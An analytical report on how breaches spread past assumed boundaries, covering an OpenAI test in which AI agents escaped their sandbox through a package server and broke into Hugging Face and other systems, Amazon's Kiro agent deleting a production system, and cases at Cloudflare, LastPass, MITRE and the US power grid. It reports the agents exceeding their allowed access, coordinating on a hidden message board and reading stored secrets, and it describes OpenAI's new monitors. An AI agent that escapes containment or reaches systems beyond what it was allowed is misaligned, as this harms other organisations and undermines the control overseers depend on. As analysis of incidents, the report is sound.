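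Some people at OpenAI had seen the message board before the restart. An internal team had observed an agent using it in late May, and the on-call staff had traced activity to it in June. Yet OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published alongside the technical report, that the board's existence and importance were not apparent to the leaders handling the July incident. Their decision may have been reasonable for the problem they knew about, a broken server. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary it wrote "should have".

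OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its data. It evidently did not suspect that its own test might have caused the breach, which had peaked between 11 and 13 July. An organisation that expects a test to stay in its sandbox has little reason to connect that test with news of a break-in elsewhere.

OpenAI does not explain why the alert on 19 July led to a full response when the June alert had not. The July alert concerned unusual use of accounts and permissions, which security staff may take more seriously than scanning during a hacking test. The July outage may also have made them more cautious. Even so, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and the agents had read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets at 14:43, before staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. OpenAI had to stop a whole set of tests and did not yet have a quick way to do it.

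### How far the agents got

At Hugging Face, agents ran their own commands on 41 production workers, which process the datasets that users upload. They gained full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for the company's cloud services, private network and messaging platform. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets, and said the company had checked its published software and found it clean.

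Agents separately gained administrator control of the OpenAI research cluster that ran the sandboxes. The 956 secrets they read included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says that this activity did not contribute to the Hugging Face breach, so agents had reached important systems from the package server by two separate routes. OpenAI also says that the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

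The case belongs under the last of this report's four incident outcomes because the harm reached another organisation. Besides breaking into Hugging Face, agents broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used someone's account on an unnamed service to store files. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised.

### How far the case applies elsewhere

OpenAI emphasises that the agents ran without its product safeguards. After the incident, it measured how readily a model compromised surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym tests, and found that ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce this tendency more than 100-fold. This suggests that an ordinary coding agent is far less likely to behave this way. It does not excuse the choice of server, because OpenAI knew the safeguards were off and was relying on isolation to contain the agents.

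OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, which it had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The company gave some agents far more room to reason than its customers get. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) puts the processor time for the whole chain of events at 3 million hours. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

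But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public, also took part. One agent using it repeated a technique another agent had developed and ran code on a Hugging Face worker, although it got much less access than the research model. OpenAI also expects many other companies' models, including open ones, to have comparable abilities soon, so a caveat based on how capable the research model was in July 2026 will not hold for long.

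The strongest caveat is that nobody knew about the flaws in the package server, so keeping it fully updated would not have prevented the escape, and even a careful assessor could not have listed the flaws in advance. JFrog confirms that they were unknown. It has an interest in saying so about its own product, but OpenAI gives the same account.

Without knowing about any flaw, an assessor could still have seen that the server connected isolated agents to the internet and that many of them shared a credential that let them save files. The caveat also does not cover everything that followed, because the first Hugging Face credentials the agents used were already exposed on the internet, and the flaw that gave them control of a machine at OpenAI on 19 July was already public.

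JFrog now advises its customers to assume that agents will find and use any resource they can access. An assessor who took this literally would rate almost everything on a connected network high by reach, because any server might have an unknown flaw that gives access to the next. To decide where a path ends, an assessor could reasonably stop only where a second barrier would still hold if the first failed. The package server would have failed that test, because once agents could misuse it, they could reach the internet.

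Other developers have since disclosed incidents in which the test environments lacked isolation from the start. Anthropic counts four in which its models got into outside systems from test environments that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a similar error by Irregular, a company that tests Meta's models.

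### OpenAI's lesson and its new design

In its technical report, OpenAI says that accidental security gaps often come from human error, several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, or people changing "a system that may not initially seem to be relevant to security" without enough knowledge of security. This is general advice and does not name the package server, but the server fits the description closely. Whoever allowed agents to save files on it was probably thinking about installing software, much as the administrators in Dunagan and colleagues' study of Windows permissions were thinking about one machine at a time.

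OpenAI says that removing direct internet access was not enough when workloads could still reach the internet indirectly through shared services. This amounts to judging a system by what it can reach. OpenAI removed the package server from this part of its research environment and says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the other supporting services that risky workloads can still use.

Under the new design, OpenAI is limiting outgoing connections from all its research clusters to approved destinations, setting a common standard for monitoring, and adding controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network restrictions. High-risk workloads must also run in stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network isolation. They may not reach the internet, even indirectly, except through a controlled service that supplies stored copies of web content.

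OpenAI says the design assumes that any single workload, service or machine may be compromised. Even if an entire cluster were compromised, there should be few or no routes out. An owner who relies on this kind of design has to make sure the layers are independent, but doesn't need to predict which component will fail.

OpenAI has also changed its rules for responding to alerts. It now requires automated monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The monitors examine the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. On 27 June the test continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule would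 cover an alert like the one on 27 June only if the monitors rated it that severe.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is weak evidence of how well the monitors work, because OpenAI improved them using what it learned from the incident, so they would be expected to catch it. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and no one acted on the June alert. To address this, OpenAI has set clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

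These measures are disruptive. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had delayed the release of its next model, Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices. The company's largest planned training run was also on hold. It would have been less disruptive to protect only the obviously dangerous tests.

The trouble began with tasks that did not look dangerous. On 8 May, an agent working on a spreadsheet during training could not open some linked files. It tried to reach the internet through the package server, failed, and accidentally left a file there. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database wrote the first message on the board, asking other agents to upload the file if they found it. Extra protection for only the hacking tests would not have covered either agent.

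## Compromises that stayed contained, and one wrongly declared contained

Almost every incident described so far spread to something important, but owners are more likely to publish accounts of incidents that do. Cloudflare, MITRE, OpenAI and Amazon have each described a break-in or error that the organization says affected only a limited part of its systems. LastPass made a similar claim in August 2022, while an attacker was copying its customers' backups.

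### Barriers that refused an intruder

Cloudflare runs a network that carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites. In October 2023 an intruder broke into Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, and obtained Cloudflare credentials. According to Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, Cloudflare meant to replace all the credentials but missed four out of thousands because it wrongly believed those four were unused. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, Cloudflare had replaced 99.8% of them.

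Three of the four credentials gave access to the Atlassian software in which Cloudflare kept its internal wiki, bug database and source code, and one of these had administrator rights over the bug database. In November the intruder read 202 wiki pages and 36 entries in the bug database, some of them about Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. The intruder also copied 76 of the company's 11,904 code repositories to the Atlassian server. Cloudflare could not tell whether the copies had left its network, so it assumed they had.

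This case resembles the hypothetical one in which a wiki server led to a build server and then to payroll. Cloudflare's intruder tried to get into the build system and the systems for network configuration, alerts and software releases. Prince and colleagues report that every attempt failed, and credit access controls, firewall rules and physical security keys. The intruder also tried a server in a São Paulo data centre that had not yet opened, but could not log in, even though Cloudflare was not enforcing a rule that should have restricted access to that server.

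The intruder had been active for nine days before an alert reached the security team, so fast detection did not contain the breach. Staff disabled the administrator account 35 minutes after the alert, but the intruder's last recorded activity came almost 19 hours after it. At the water utility that CISA tested, by contrast, quick isolation stopped the red team on three workstations.

This is the strongest of the four cases because the failed attempts show that a capable intruder tried to reach other systems and could not. Cloudflare credits the kind of access tools it sells, so it has a commercial interest in this explanation. But CrowdStrike, which Cloudflare hired to investigate independently, found no activity that Cloudflare had missed.

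Whether the breach counts as contained depends on how Cloudflare rated its source code. If Cloudflare considered the code more important than the wiki, the breach was not contained, because the intruder reached the code. Prince and colleagues say only that Cloudflare has long considered its code less precious than that of companies that distribute software to users, and that it worried more about secrets stored in the code. The intruder did not reach the customer databases or the global network, which were presumably more important than the code or the wiki.

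Even so, the response was Cloudflare's highest priority for more than a month. The company replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems and restarted every machine in its global network. It replaced the São Paulo equipment even though the manufacturers had found nothing wrong with it. It also physically separated its test and staging systems, which suggests that it no longer considered the existing separation good enough.

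Barriers can hold for much longer than nine days. According to MITRE's *Dark Reading*, a summary of a trade press article, intruders spent more than 300 days unnoticed at Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a US utility, but segmentation kept them out of the network that runs its equipment. Multifactor authentication likewise kept CISA's red team out of one sensitive system in the team's first published test.

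### Containment that needed somebody to act

MITRE, a nonprofit that manages research centres for the US government, publishes a widely used catalogue of intruders' techniques. In January 2024 intruders got into NERVE, an unclassified network that MITRE's researchers share with outside partners. Duo's *Nation-State Actors Exploited Ivanti Bugs to Hit MITRE* (2024) reports that MITRE had followed advice from the government and from MITRE's supplier of remote access equipment. But it did not notice the intruders moving into the software that ran NERVE's virtual machines, and it confirmed the breach only in April.

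MITRE (2024) announced on 19 April that it had found no indication that the breach had affected its main enterprise network or its partners' systems. It did not say what had kept the intruders out. Illumio's *Learnings From 3 Recent Cyberattacks Point to Zero Trust Segmentation* credits segmentation, which Illumio sells. But in the passage it quotes, MITRE says that changing the firewall rules at NERVE's edge was not enough because NERVE had connections to laboratories across the enterprise. MITRE had to shut down access infrastructure and isolate systems.

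MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, also urged the industry to divide its networks into smaller segments, which suggests that MITRE's own divisions had not worked well. For roughly three months, either some barrier kept the intruders out of the main network or they were satisfied with the research network. MITRE was still checking how far they had gone when it made its April statement, and it did not mention the main network when it later announced that the investigation was over.

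In May 2026, a poisoned version of a common software package got onto two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the attackers took a limited number of credentials from code repositories the two employees could use. The company found no evidence that the attackers had reached production systems or user data. OpenAI was already introducing settings that would have blocked the package, but the two devices did not have them yet. Staff isolated the affected systems, ended user sessions, replaced the credentials in the repositories and temporarily restricted the release of new code.

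Those repositories also contained the certificates that computers and phones use to check that an app comes from OpenAI. Anyone who had them could have tried to pass off a malicious app as ChatGPT, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had. It worked with operating system makers to stop new apps from getting approval under the old certificates, and it told Mac users to update their OpenAI apps by 12 June because older versions might stop working.

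OpenAI may well be right that the attack did not reach production, but that does not mean the attack was contained. The company has not published any ratings, but a repository with signing certificates for its apps is surely more important than one employee's device. If so, the attack reached something rated higher, and quick work afterwards prevented further harm.

### Amazon's outage and its coding agent

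Of the four cases, only Amazon's involved damage from an AI agent. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had suffered a 13-hour outage the previous December after engineers let its coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report. Kiro reportedly had the same level of permissions as a human operator, and AWS did not require a second person to review its changes.

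Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* reports that the region was in China. Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about the outage.

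The two accounts of the December outage are mostly compatible. The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage* quotes Amazon saying the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". An agent could have chosen a destructive fix, and a misconfigured role could have allowed it. Amazon is right that the role determined how much damage was possible, whoever used it. But the risk also depends on how likely the user is to do something destructive with those permissions, and a human engineer might have been less willing to delete a working system to repair it.

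Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about whether there was a second outage. A senior Amazon employee told the newspaper that AI tools had been involved in two recent outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the claim of a second event affecting AWS is entirely false. Neither has published anything that settles the matter.

Amazon does not explain why the damage stopped at one service. The separation between its regions may have helped, the role may have covered nothing else, or the agent may have had no reason to touch anything beyond the problem it was trying to fix. Intruders at Cloudflare tested the barriers by trying to get past them, but an agent that stops after deleting one thing doesn't test any. Amazon's phrase "extremely limited" fairly describes the damage, but not how much the role could have destroyed. Similarly, PocketOS's token had presumably been used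 only to manage web domains until an agent found it and did something worse with it.

Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack points out that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

The outage also shows how contained incidents go unreported. Amazon gave its public account about two months later, to rebut a newspaper article. If nobody had spoken to the newspaper, an agent's mistake with limited consequences would probably have stayed in Amazon's internal records.

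### Low stakes or good barriers

The best example of a harmless system in these cases is the cloud environment that supported Cloudflare's app marketplace, which an intruder entered using the fourth of the company's forgotten credentials. The breach had no further consequences because Cloudflare had cut the environment off from its global network and kept no customer data there.

A developer who called that environment low-stakes would have been right, but only because somebody had separated it from everything else. Cloudflare had classed the environment's credential as "unused", along with the one that had administrator rights over the bug database. The label was wrong for both, and it didn't show that one was far more dangerous than the other.

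The importance of a system's contents and the barriers around it are hard to treat as rival explanations for containment. A system that holds little limits what an intruder can take from it directly, and barriers limit what the intruder can do next. Amazon's is the only contained case in which barriers may have played no part, and the agent's task may have limited the compromise instead.

### How LastPass came to announce containment

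LastPass keeps its customers' passwords in encrypted vaults, each opened with a master password that only the customer knows. In August 2022 an intruder took over a developer's company laptop and used it to enter LastPass's development environment. The environment contained no customer data, but the intruder took 14 of about 200 code repositories.

LastPass also kept backups of its customer database in cloud storage. *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025), a decision by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, explains that reading the backups required both an access key for the storage and an encryption key for the data. LastPass stored the encryption key among its code in encrypted form, and the key to decrypt it was in the LastPass vaults of four senior employees. The stolen repositories included the encrypted key, which was useless without the decryption key.

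LastPass prioritized replacing the credentials the intruder could read. It also replaced the storage access keys between 16 and 18 August. It believed the encrypted key was still safe, and replaced it only later, during a six-week rebuild of the development environment.

This order was sensible if the other keys were out of reach. But on 12 August, the day after the first alert, an intruder had got into the home computer of one of the four employees. On 20 August the intruder exported that employee's work vault, which held both missing keys, so replacing the access keys two days earlier had achieved very little.

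| Date in 2022 | What LastPass told the public | What the intruder was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 25 August | It had "achieved a state of containment" | Copying backups, as they had been since 19 August |
| 15 September | The investigation was complete, and the intruder had been active for only four days | Still copying, until 22 September |
| 30 November | Somebody had used information from the August breach to reach some customer information | Last seen on 26 October |
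| 22 December | This included backups of customers' vaults | No known activity |

The copying dates come from the ICO. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the intruder copied a backup of the customer database on 14 August, which would mean the theft began even earlier.

In the September statement, reproduced in *12-22-2022* (Toubba, 2022), LastPass's chief executive gave three reasons for believing customers were safe. The development environment was physically separate from production and had no direct connection to it, it held no customer data, and LastPass did not know anyone's master password. LastPass still stands by all three, and they may all be true. But the intruder reached the backups with stolen keys and did not need a connection between development and production.

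LastPass (2023) later described both the development environment and the backup storage as "non-production". That label was accurate, as was "test" for Microsoft's tenant. But the backups held the same customer data as the production database, so rating systems by the data they held would have put both in the same category. Such a rating would not have helped with the stolen code, because the danger there came from what the encrypted key could open.

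### Why nobody noticed

Outside experts also thought the August breach was minor. Computer Weekly's *LastPass breach limited in scale and well-managed, say experts* reported widespread praise for the company's quick and open response. It also warned that the stolen code could later help someone compromise LastPass or its customers. This forecast was better than LastPass's own, although nobody outside the company could have known about the encrypted key.

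LastPass wrongly declared the breach contained even though it had hired an outside firm, Mandiant, to help investigate. The methods used on the developer's laptop and the home computer differed, and LastPass wrote in a February 2023 advisory, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, that the connection was not obvious at first. The theft also looked like ordinary work because the intruder used a real employee's credentials. Neither LastPass nor the ICO has established that the same person or group was behind both break-ins.

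An alert finally came on 15 October, when the intruder tried something the stolen account did not normally do. LastPass had recently begun separating from a sister company, GoTo, and the alert went to a mailing list of GoTo employees and just one LastPass employee. According to the ICO, confusion about who should investigate kept the LastPass security team from learning of the alerts until 2 November, 18 days later.

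The intruder took the email addresses of 1,631,410 people in the UK alone, and copies of 1,216,107 UK customers' vaults. GoTo, another company that shared the cloud storage, also lost encrypted backups.

Each vault was also encrypted with a key derived from its owner's master password. The ICO had seen no evidence that anyone had read the vaults' contents, but Toubba warned that an intruder could guess weak master passwords. ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach* reports that the independent investigator ZachXBT found that thieves had stolen $12.38 million in cryptocurrency from LastPass users over two days in December 2024. If the thieves used passwords from the stolen vaults, the encryption failed to protect at least some customers.

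The ICO fined LastPass £1,228,283 for letting employees open their work vaults on personal devices and link work and personal accounts under one master password. It did not fine the company for announcing containment too early. In *Password manager provider fined* (2025), the ICO advised organisations to restrict access to specific groups of users where they identify a risk. LastPass had already restricted the crucial key to four people, but one of them opened a work vault on a computer that the company did not control and that also ran a home media server with a known flaw.

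### What a claim of containment is worth

Cloudflare and LastPass both lost encrypted secrets along with their source code. Cloudflare replaced its secrets immediately, even though it considered the encryption strong. Unlike LastPass, it had just learned what could happen when it failed to replace a few credentials. An outsider reading an announcement that a breach is contained could check whether the company has replaced every secret the intruder took, or only those it believes the intruder can use.

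Cloudflare, OpenAI and LastPass wrote "no evidence" in their statements, and MITRE wrote "no indication". The reliability of such a statement depends on how likely the investigators were to find evidence if it existed, which readers can't tell from the wording. Suppose that 30 out of 100 breaches spread to something important. If investigators detected nine in ten of those, they would report no evidence of spread in 73 cases and be wrong in three, or about 4%. If they detected only half, they would report no evidence in 85 cases and be wrong in 15, or about 18%.

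LastPass could not distinguish the intruder from its own engineer, and MITRE had already missed one move within its research network, so finding no further signs of intrusion was weak evidence that either breach was contained. Cloudflare had records of what the intruder tried and failed to open. It published its account more than a month after the intruder's last known activity, when CrowdStrike had also finished a separate investigation. LastPass first announced containment two weeks after the first alert.

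It is easier to trust a company about the extent of an outage than of a theft. If Amazon's outage had affected storage or computing across several regions, many customers would have noticed and said so. LastPass customers could not tell that somebody had copied their vaults, because the originals still worked. OpenAI's statement about its two devices also concerns theft and came soon after the attack, so it deserves more caution than Amazon's claim about how many services went down.

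## How power companies rated their own critical assets

North American power companies had to put their ratings in writing beforehand, because their legal duties depended on them. For the incidents in this report, readers have to infer most of the ratings from what an organisation did or said afterwards. The grid is therefore a long-running trial of consequence-based tiering, in which the harm a failure could cause determines how strictly an owner must protect a system. Developers could set an agent's permissions in the same way.

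The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the grid's security standards, and the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them or sends them back. The standards cover large power stations and high-voltage lines, but generally not local distribution. Joseph McClelland, the director of FERC's reliability office, told Congress that FERC could not rewrite a standard itself and that each one needed two-thirds of the industry's weighted votes (*Testimony of Joseph McClelland*, 2009). Power companies therefore had a large say in the rules they had to use to rate their own assets.

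### A list that could be empty

FERC approved the first eight standards in January 2008. Under NERC's *Standard CIP-002-1*, each company wrote its own method for assessing risk and used it once a year to list its critical assets. It had to consider its control centres, substations and power stations, and the equipment for restarting the grid after a blackout, but it decided for itself which of these were critical. It then used that list to identify its critical cyber assets, the digital devices that were essential to running a critical asset and that used certain kinds of network connection or accepted dial-up calls.

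The other security standards applied only to those devices, so a company had no duties under the standards for any device it left off the list.

A senior manager had to sign the lists every year, even if they were empty. NERC told companies to apply the standards using "reasonable business judgment". Its four levels of non-compliance covered skipped annual assessments, missing lists, and lists that nobody had approved or reviewed, but not lists that left out something important.

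FERC had noticed the problem when it approved the standards, and told NERC to have organisations with a view of the wider grid check each company's decisions. It also told NERC to delete the phrases "reasonable business judgment" and "acceptance of risk". NERC filed a version without the phrases in May 2009. But according to McClelland, it had not drafted the outside check by that July.

### The survey and Assante's letter

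NERC asked power companies which critical assets and critical cyber assets they had listed in the second half of 2008. Its chief security officer reported the results to the industry the following April in *Critical Cyber Asset Identification* (Assante, 2009). Only 29% of generation owners and operators and fewer than 63% of transmission owners had named at least one critical asset. Among all separate companies, 31% had named a critical asset and 23% a critical cyber asset, so about three-quarters had listed no devices for the other standards to protect.

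Assante was not entirely surprised by the low totals, because most of the smaller companies owned nothing that deserved the highest priority. One aim of the standards was to concentrate protection where it mattered. But he thought some companies had left out assets that qualified.

Engineers design the grid to survive the most severe single failure, and sometimes several at once. If the grid can cope without any one substation, few substations seem critical. Assante argued that this reasoning works well for accidents but less well for intruders, who can misuse equipment as well as disable it. For example, a substation has devices that disconnect a power line when they detect a fault. If one of these devices stops working, others may cover for it, but an intruder who controls them could disconnect working lines.

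An intruder can also affect many assets at once. Planners can study most ordinary failures statistically, but networked devices often share the same technology, so an attacker could remotely manipulate every device in one or several substations. Assante noted that similar failures without an attacker had already caused disturbances in the previous five years, sometimes over wide areas. He asked companies to consider what would happen to the power stations connected to a substation if somebody misused the substation or if several facilities failed together.

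Assante also criticised some companies for apparently assuming that nothing was critical and then adding assets to the list. He suggested that they start by assuming that every asset was critical and then rule out the ones they could show were not. Both approaches should give the same answer for an asset that has been properly assessed, but only Assante's protects an asset that nobody has assessed. Vercel's optional label for sensitive settings had the same weakness as the companies' approach, because customers who made no decision got the lower protection.

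Companies had some excuse for overlooking misuse. NERC defined a critical asset as one that would affect the grid if "destroyed, degraded, or otherwise rendered unavailable", which describes losing the asset and doesn't mention somebody operating it wrongly. A company could therefore have applied the definition carefully and still missed misuse, the danger that worried Assante most.

### What the percentages can show

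In *2009 FERC Cybersecurity Letter*, FERC's chairman, Wellinghoff (2009), accepted that the survey was worrying but warned against reading too much into it. He pointed out that it had counted small companies equally with large ones that owned many more generating units, so nobody could tell what share of the country's generating capacity the 29% owned.

Suppose that 100 companies own power stations, and the 29 largest own 90% of the capacity. If only those 29 named a critical asset, the survey result would be 29%, even though the other 71 companies owned just 10% of the capacity.

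The survey could also make companies look more thorough than they were. A company with 20 critical power stations counted as having named "at least one" whether it listed one or all 20, so the 29% could include companies that had left out most of their critical assets. Some companies may not have finished their assessments, because the survey came before many had to comply in full.

About seven in ten generation companies and more than a third of transmission owners reported having no critical assets, which was a good reason to check. Assante planned to examine whether 73% of the companies in two of NERC's compliance groups could really own nothing whose loss would affect the grid. But these percentages don't measure how often companies underrated an asset. To measure that, someone would have had to rate the same assets independently and compare the results, much as FERC had ordered.

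Later evidence suggests many of the empty lists may have been reasonable. NERC's *Low Impact Criteria Review Report* (2022) found that the vast majority of power stations with low-rated systems produced less than 500 megawatts, and that losing any one of them would generally be a local event. By then, companies all used the same criteria instead of their own methods. But NERC did not compare these ratings with the 2008 lists, and a small power station can still matter if an attacker can reach many others like it.

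### Honest error or avoidance

Some members of Congress thought the companies were evading their duties. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Securing the Modern Electric Grid from Physical and Cyber Attacks* (2009), the record of a hearing that July, subcommittee chairwoman Yvette Clarke said Assante's letter suggested that companies were choosing not to identify critical assets "in order to avoid securing them". The letter does not say this or suggest any other motive.

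At the same hearing, Michael J. Assante called the problem an "educational learning curve" (*Testimony of Michael J. Assante*, 2009). He said more than 1,800 companies, some with only twenty employees, had to learn about a kind of threat that was still changing.

Clarke and NERC each had a reason to favour their own explanation. Clarke was sponsoring a bill to give FERC more power, while NERC wanted the industry to keep writing its own standards. The committee also had reason to distrust NERC. Bill Pascrell, another member, recalled that NERC had once told the committee that three-quarters of the industry had dealt with a known weakness, citing a survey that NERC had never sent out.

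The rule gave companies an incentive to underrate their assets, whether or not they acted on it. A company that listed a critical cyber asset had to meet roughly forty security requirements and could face penalties for breaking them. Clarke found avoidance especially hard to understand because companies could recover the cost of security through the rates they charged customers. This weakens the financial motive, but a company would still have had to do the work and face the audits. Companies that sold power at market prices also couldn't add the cost to a regulated rate.

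The survey can't distinguish between the two explanations, because a company that made an honest mistake and one that wanted to avoid the work would both have submitted an empty list. The incentive could also have influenced the lists without anyone being dishonest. A manager who had a strong reason to prefer one answer in a doubtful case may have looked less hard for evidence against it.

### From company judgement to bright lines

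NERC first offered companies an optional method in *Critical Asset Identification*, a guideline from November 2009. To replace company judgement, NERC then wrote 17 "bright-line" criteria, fixed tests that every company would apply in the same way. FERC approved the criteria in April 2012 as part of Version 4 of the standards, but they never took effect.

NERC had meanwhile designed a more thorough change, Version 5, which used three tiers. FERC's order approving it, *Version 5 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2013), let companies skip Version 4 and move directly to Version 5. Companies continued to identify critical assets by their own methods until Version 5 took effect, more than six years after Assante's letter.

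| Standards | How companies rated their systems | Duties for the lowest-rated systems |
|---|---|---|
| Versions 1 to 3 | By their own methods, as critical or not | None |
| Version 4 (never took effect) | By 17 uniform criteria, as critical or not | None |
| Version 5 | By uniform criteria, as high, medium or low | Basic security policies |
| CIP-003-11 (approved in 2026) | The same three tiers | Additional controls on remote access and network traffic |

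The high tier covers systems at large control centres. The medium tier covers smaller control centres, important transmission substations and systems that could affect at least 1,500 megawatts of generation at one site. NERC chose that figure because it is the average reserve that grid operators must keep ready to replace a sudden loss. Everything else falls into the low tier. An overlooked system therefore still ends up in the weakest tier, as it would have under the approach Assante criticised, but companies now have some duties for systems in that tier.

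Version 5 also added misuse to its definition of covered devices, but a device counts only if its failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes of when it is needed. This leaves out equipment that could cause harm more slowly. FERC told NERC to survey companies about what the time limit excluded.

If a power station had two 800-megawatt units on one control network, a fault there could stop both. The loss of 1,600 megawatts would exceed the 1,500-megawatt threshold, so the control system belonged in the medium tier. According to NERC's later review, many companies that found such systems divided them so that each part could affect less generation. NERC presents this segmentation as a benefit of the criterion.

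This is the best evidence in the record that companies respond to the duties attached to a rating. Under CIP-002-1, a company could avoid those duties by leaving an asset off its list, but under the new criterion it had to change the power station itself. Companies still had an incentive to get a low rating, but it now encouraged them to reduce a system's blast radius. However, both halves of the divided system could then get the low tier's lighter protection, and an intruder who got into both could still stop 1,600 megawatts.

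### Many low-rated systems at once

FERC found in 2013 that the rules for the new low tier required no specific controls and gave no objective way to judge whether a company's own controls were good enough. It told NERC to fix this. Companies must now control physical and electronic access to sites with low-rated systems, prepare for incidents, train staff in security awareness and check portable devices for malicious software.

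Power companies must identify the sites that contain low-rated systems, but they do not have to list the systems themselves. ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that work with NERC, explains this in its guidance, *CIP low impact from the ground up*. NERC says that Version 5 extended the standards to millions of devices, and that handling every low-rated one separately would take attention away from more important systems. This is a sensible trade-off, but it leaves gaps in what NERC knows. In its 2022 review, NERC could not say how many low-rated sites sent operational traffic over public networks with only a firewall for protection.

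NERC began the review after an attack on SolarWinds, a maker of widely used network management software, became public in December 2020. Earlier that year, NERC's board had adopted a change under which systems at certain control centres would have been rated low if the centre fell below a numerical threshold. The board withdrew the change in February 2021, saying that recent attacks called for more caution about criteria that might let companies rate more systems low.

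The reviewers concluded that low-rated systems really are low-impact on their own. Lightning and mechanical faults regularly disconnect lines and power stations, and the grid keeps running. A cyberattack that disconnected the same equipment would do no more harm. Most organisations on the review team represented power companies or grid operators, which had an interest in keeping the ratings low, but their argument is based on how the grid behaves in ordinary operation.

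The effects of a coordinated attack on several low-rated systems add up. Four power stations of 400 megawatts each are well below the 1,500-megawatt threshold, but together they produce 1,600. Control centres are rated high because they can affect many sites, and an intruder with remote access to enough low-rated systems could have a similar effect without breaking into a control centre. NERC concluded that such an attack could affect an entire interconnection, one of the large regional networks that make up the grid.

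Rating each system separately cannot capture this risk, however accurate the ratings are. NIST's high water mark has the same limitation, since a thousand low ratings still produce a low overall rating. NERC could have moved many systems into a higher tier, but the reviewers recommended keeping the ratings and strengthening the minimum protection. They were most concerned about unauthorised remote access and malicious software that spreads between sites. The existing rules did not require companies to check remote users' identities before letting them into networks with low-rated systems.

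FERC had reason to take low-impact assets seriously. In a 2023 news release about a narrower rule on suppliers' remote access, FERC's chairman at the time said that the "vast majority" of assets were low-impact and that he expected their number to grow.

### Where the new rule stands

NERC submitted the stronger minimum, CIP-003-11, in December 2024. FERC approved it without changes on 19 March 2026, almost 17 years after Assante warned about attacks on many assets at once. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) took effect on 26 May, but companies don't have to comply until the date set in NERC's implementation plan. The existing rules for low-rated systems remain in force until then.

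Where outside networks can connect to a site with low-rated systems, CIP-003-11 requires companies to authenticate remote users, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious communications to or from the site. FERC also expects these controls to make it harder for an intruder to use a low-rated system to reach one rated medium or high, a risk that goes beyond the original concern about many small failures.

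The rule covers 1,673 US companies. FERC estimates that the paperwork will cost each company about $15,000 over three years, and that each of the 406 small companies will also have a one-time cost of about $19,000 to put the rule into practice.

Two members of the public told FERC that the rule was too weak. Tammer Haddad objected that the rule required companies to detect intruders but added no duty to respond to them. FERC replied that companies already needed incident response plans and encouraged NERC to include response times in future guidance. Haddad's concern is reasonable, given how little the alerts at CISA's Organisation A achieved.

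Michael Ravnitzky objected that the proposal had no explicit requirement on lateral movement, and asked FERC to require segmentation or an equivalent protection. FERC thought the new controls and NERC's planned work would address some of this risk. Authentication would help keep out intruders who have no login details, but a company that requires only a password could still let in someone who had stolen one.

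On the same day, FERC approved an updated definition of a control centre, which it said would help companies identify and protect high-risk assets. Ravnitzky wanted a study of how an attack might progress from low-rated systems to affect the wider grid, but FERC declined to order one. NERC had argued that the study would duplicate its own security plan, published in January 2026. That plan covers lateral movement and coordinated attacks, but doesn't set fixed dates for each of its recommendations.

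## What the cases share, where they differ, and how well people rate importance

The table covers eleven incidents and one of CISA's tests. The second column gives the owner's view of the system where each case began, as far as anyone has published it.

| Where it began | Owner's view of it | Link that mattered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPL, 2018: a Raspberry Pi | None, because nobody registered it | A partner gateway without internal divisions | Reached something rated higher |
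| LastPass, 2022: development environment | Separate from production, no customer data | Keys in a senior employee's vault | Reached another organisation (GoTo) |
| Microsoft, 2023: an account in a test tenant | Legacy, non-production | A test application with elevated corporate access | Reached something rated higher, possibly other organisations |
| Cloudflare, 2023: four old credentials | Unused | Access to the software that held its wiki and code | Spread among equals, if the code ranks no higher than the wiki |
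| MITRE, 2024: research network | Unclassified, shared with partners | Connections to laboratories elsewhere in MITRE | Spread among equals, as far as MITRE reported |
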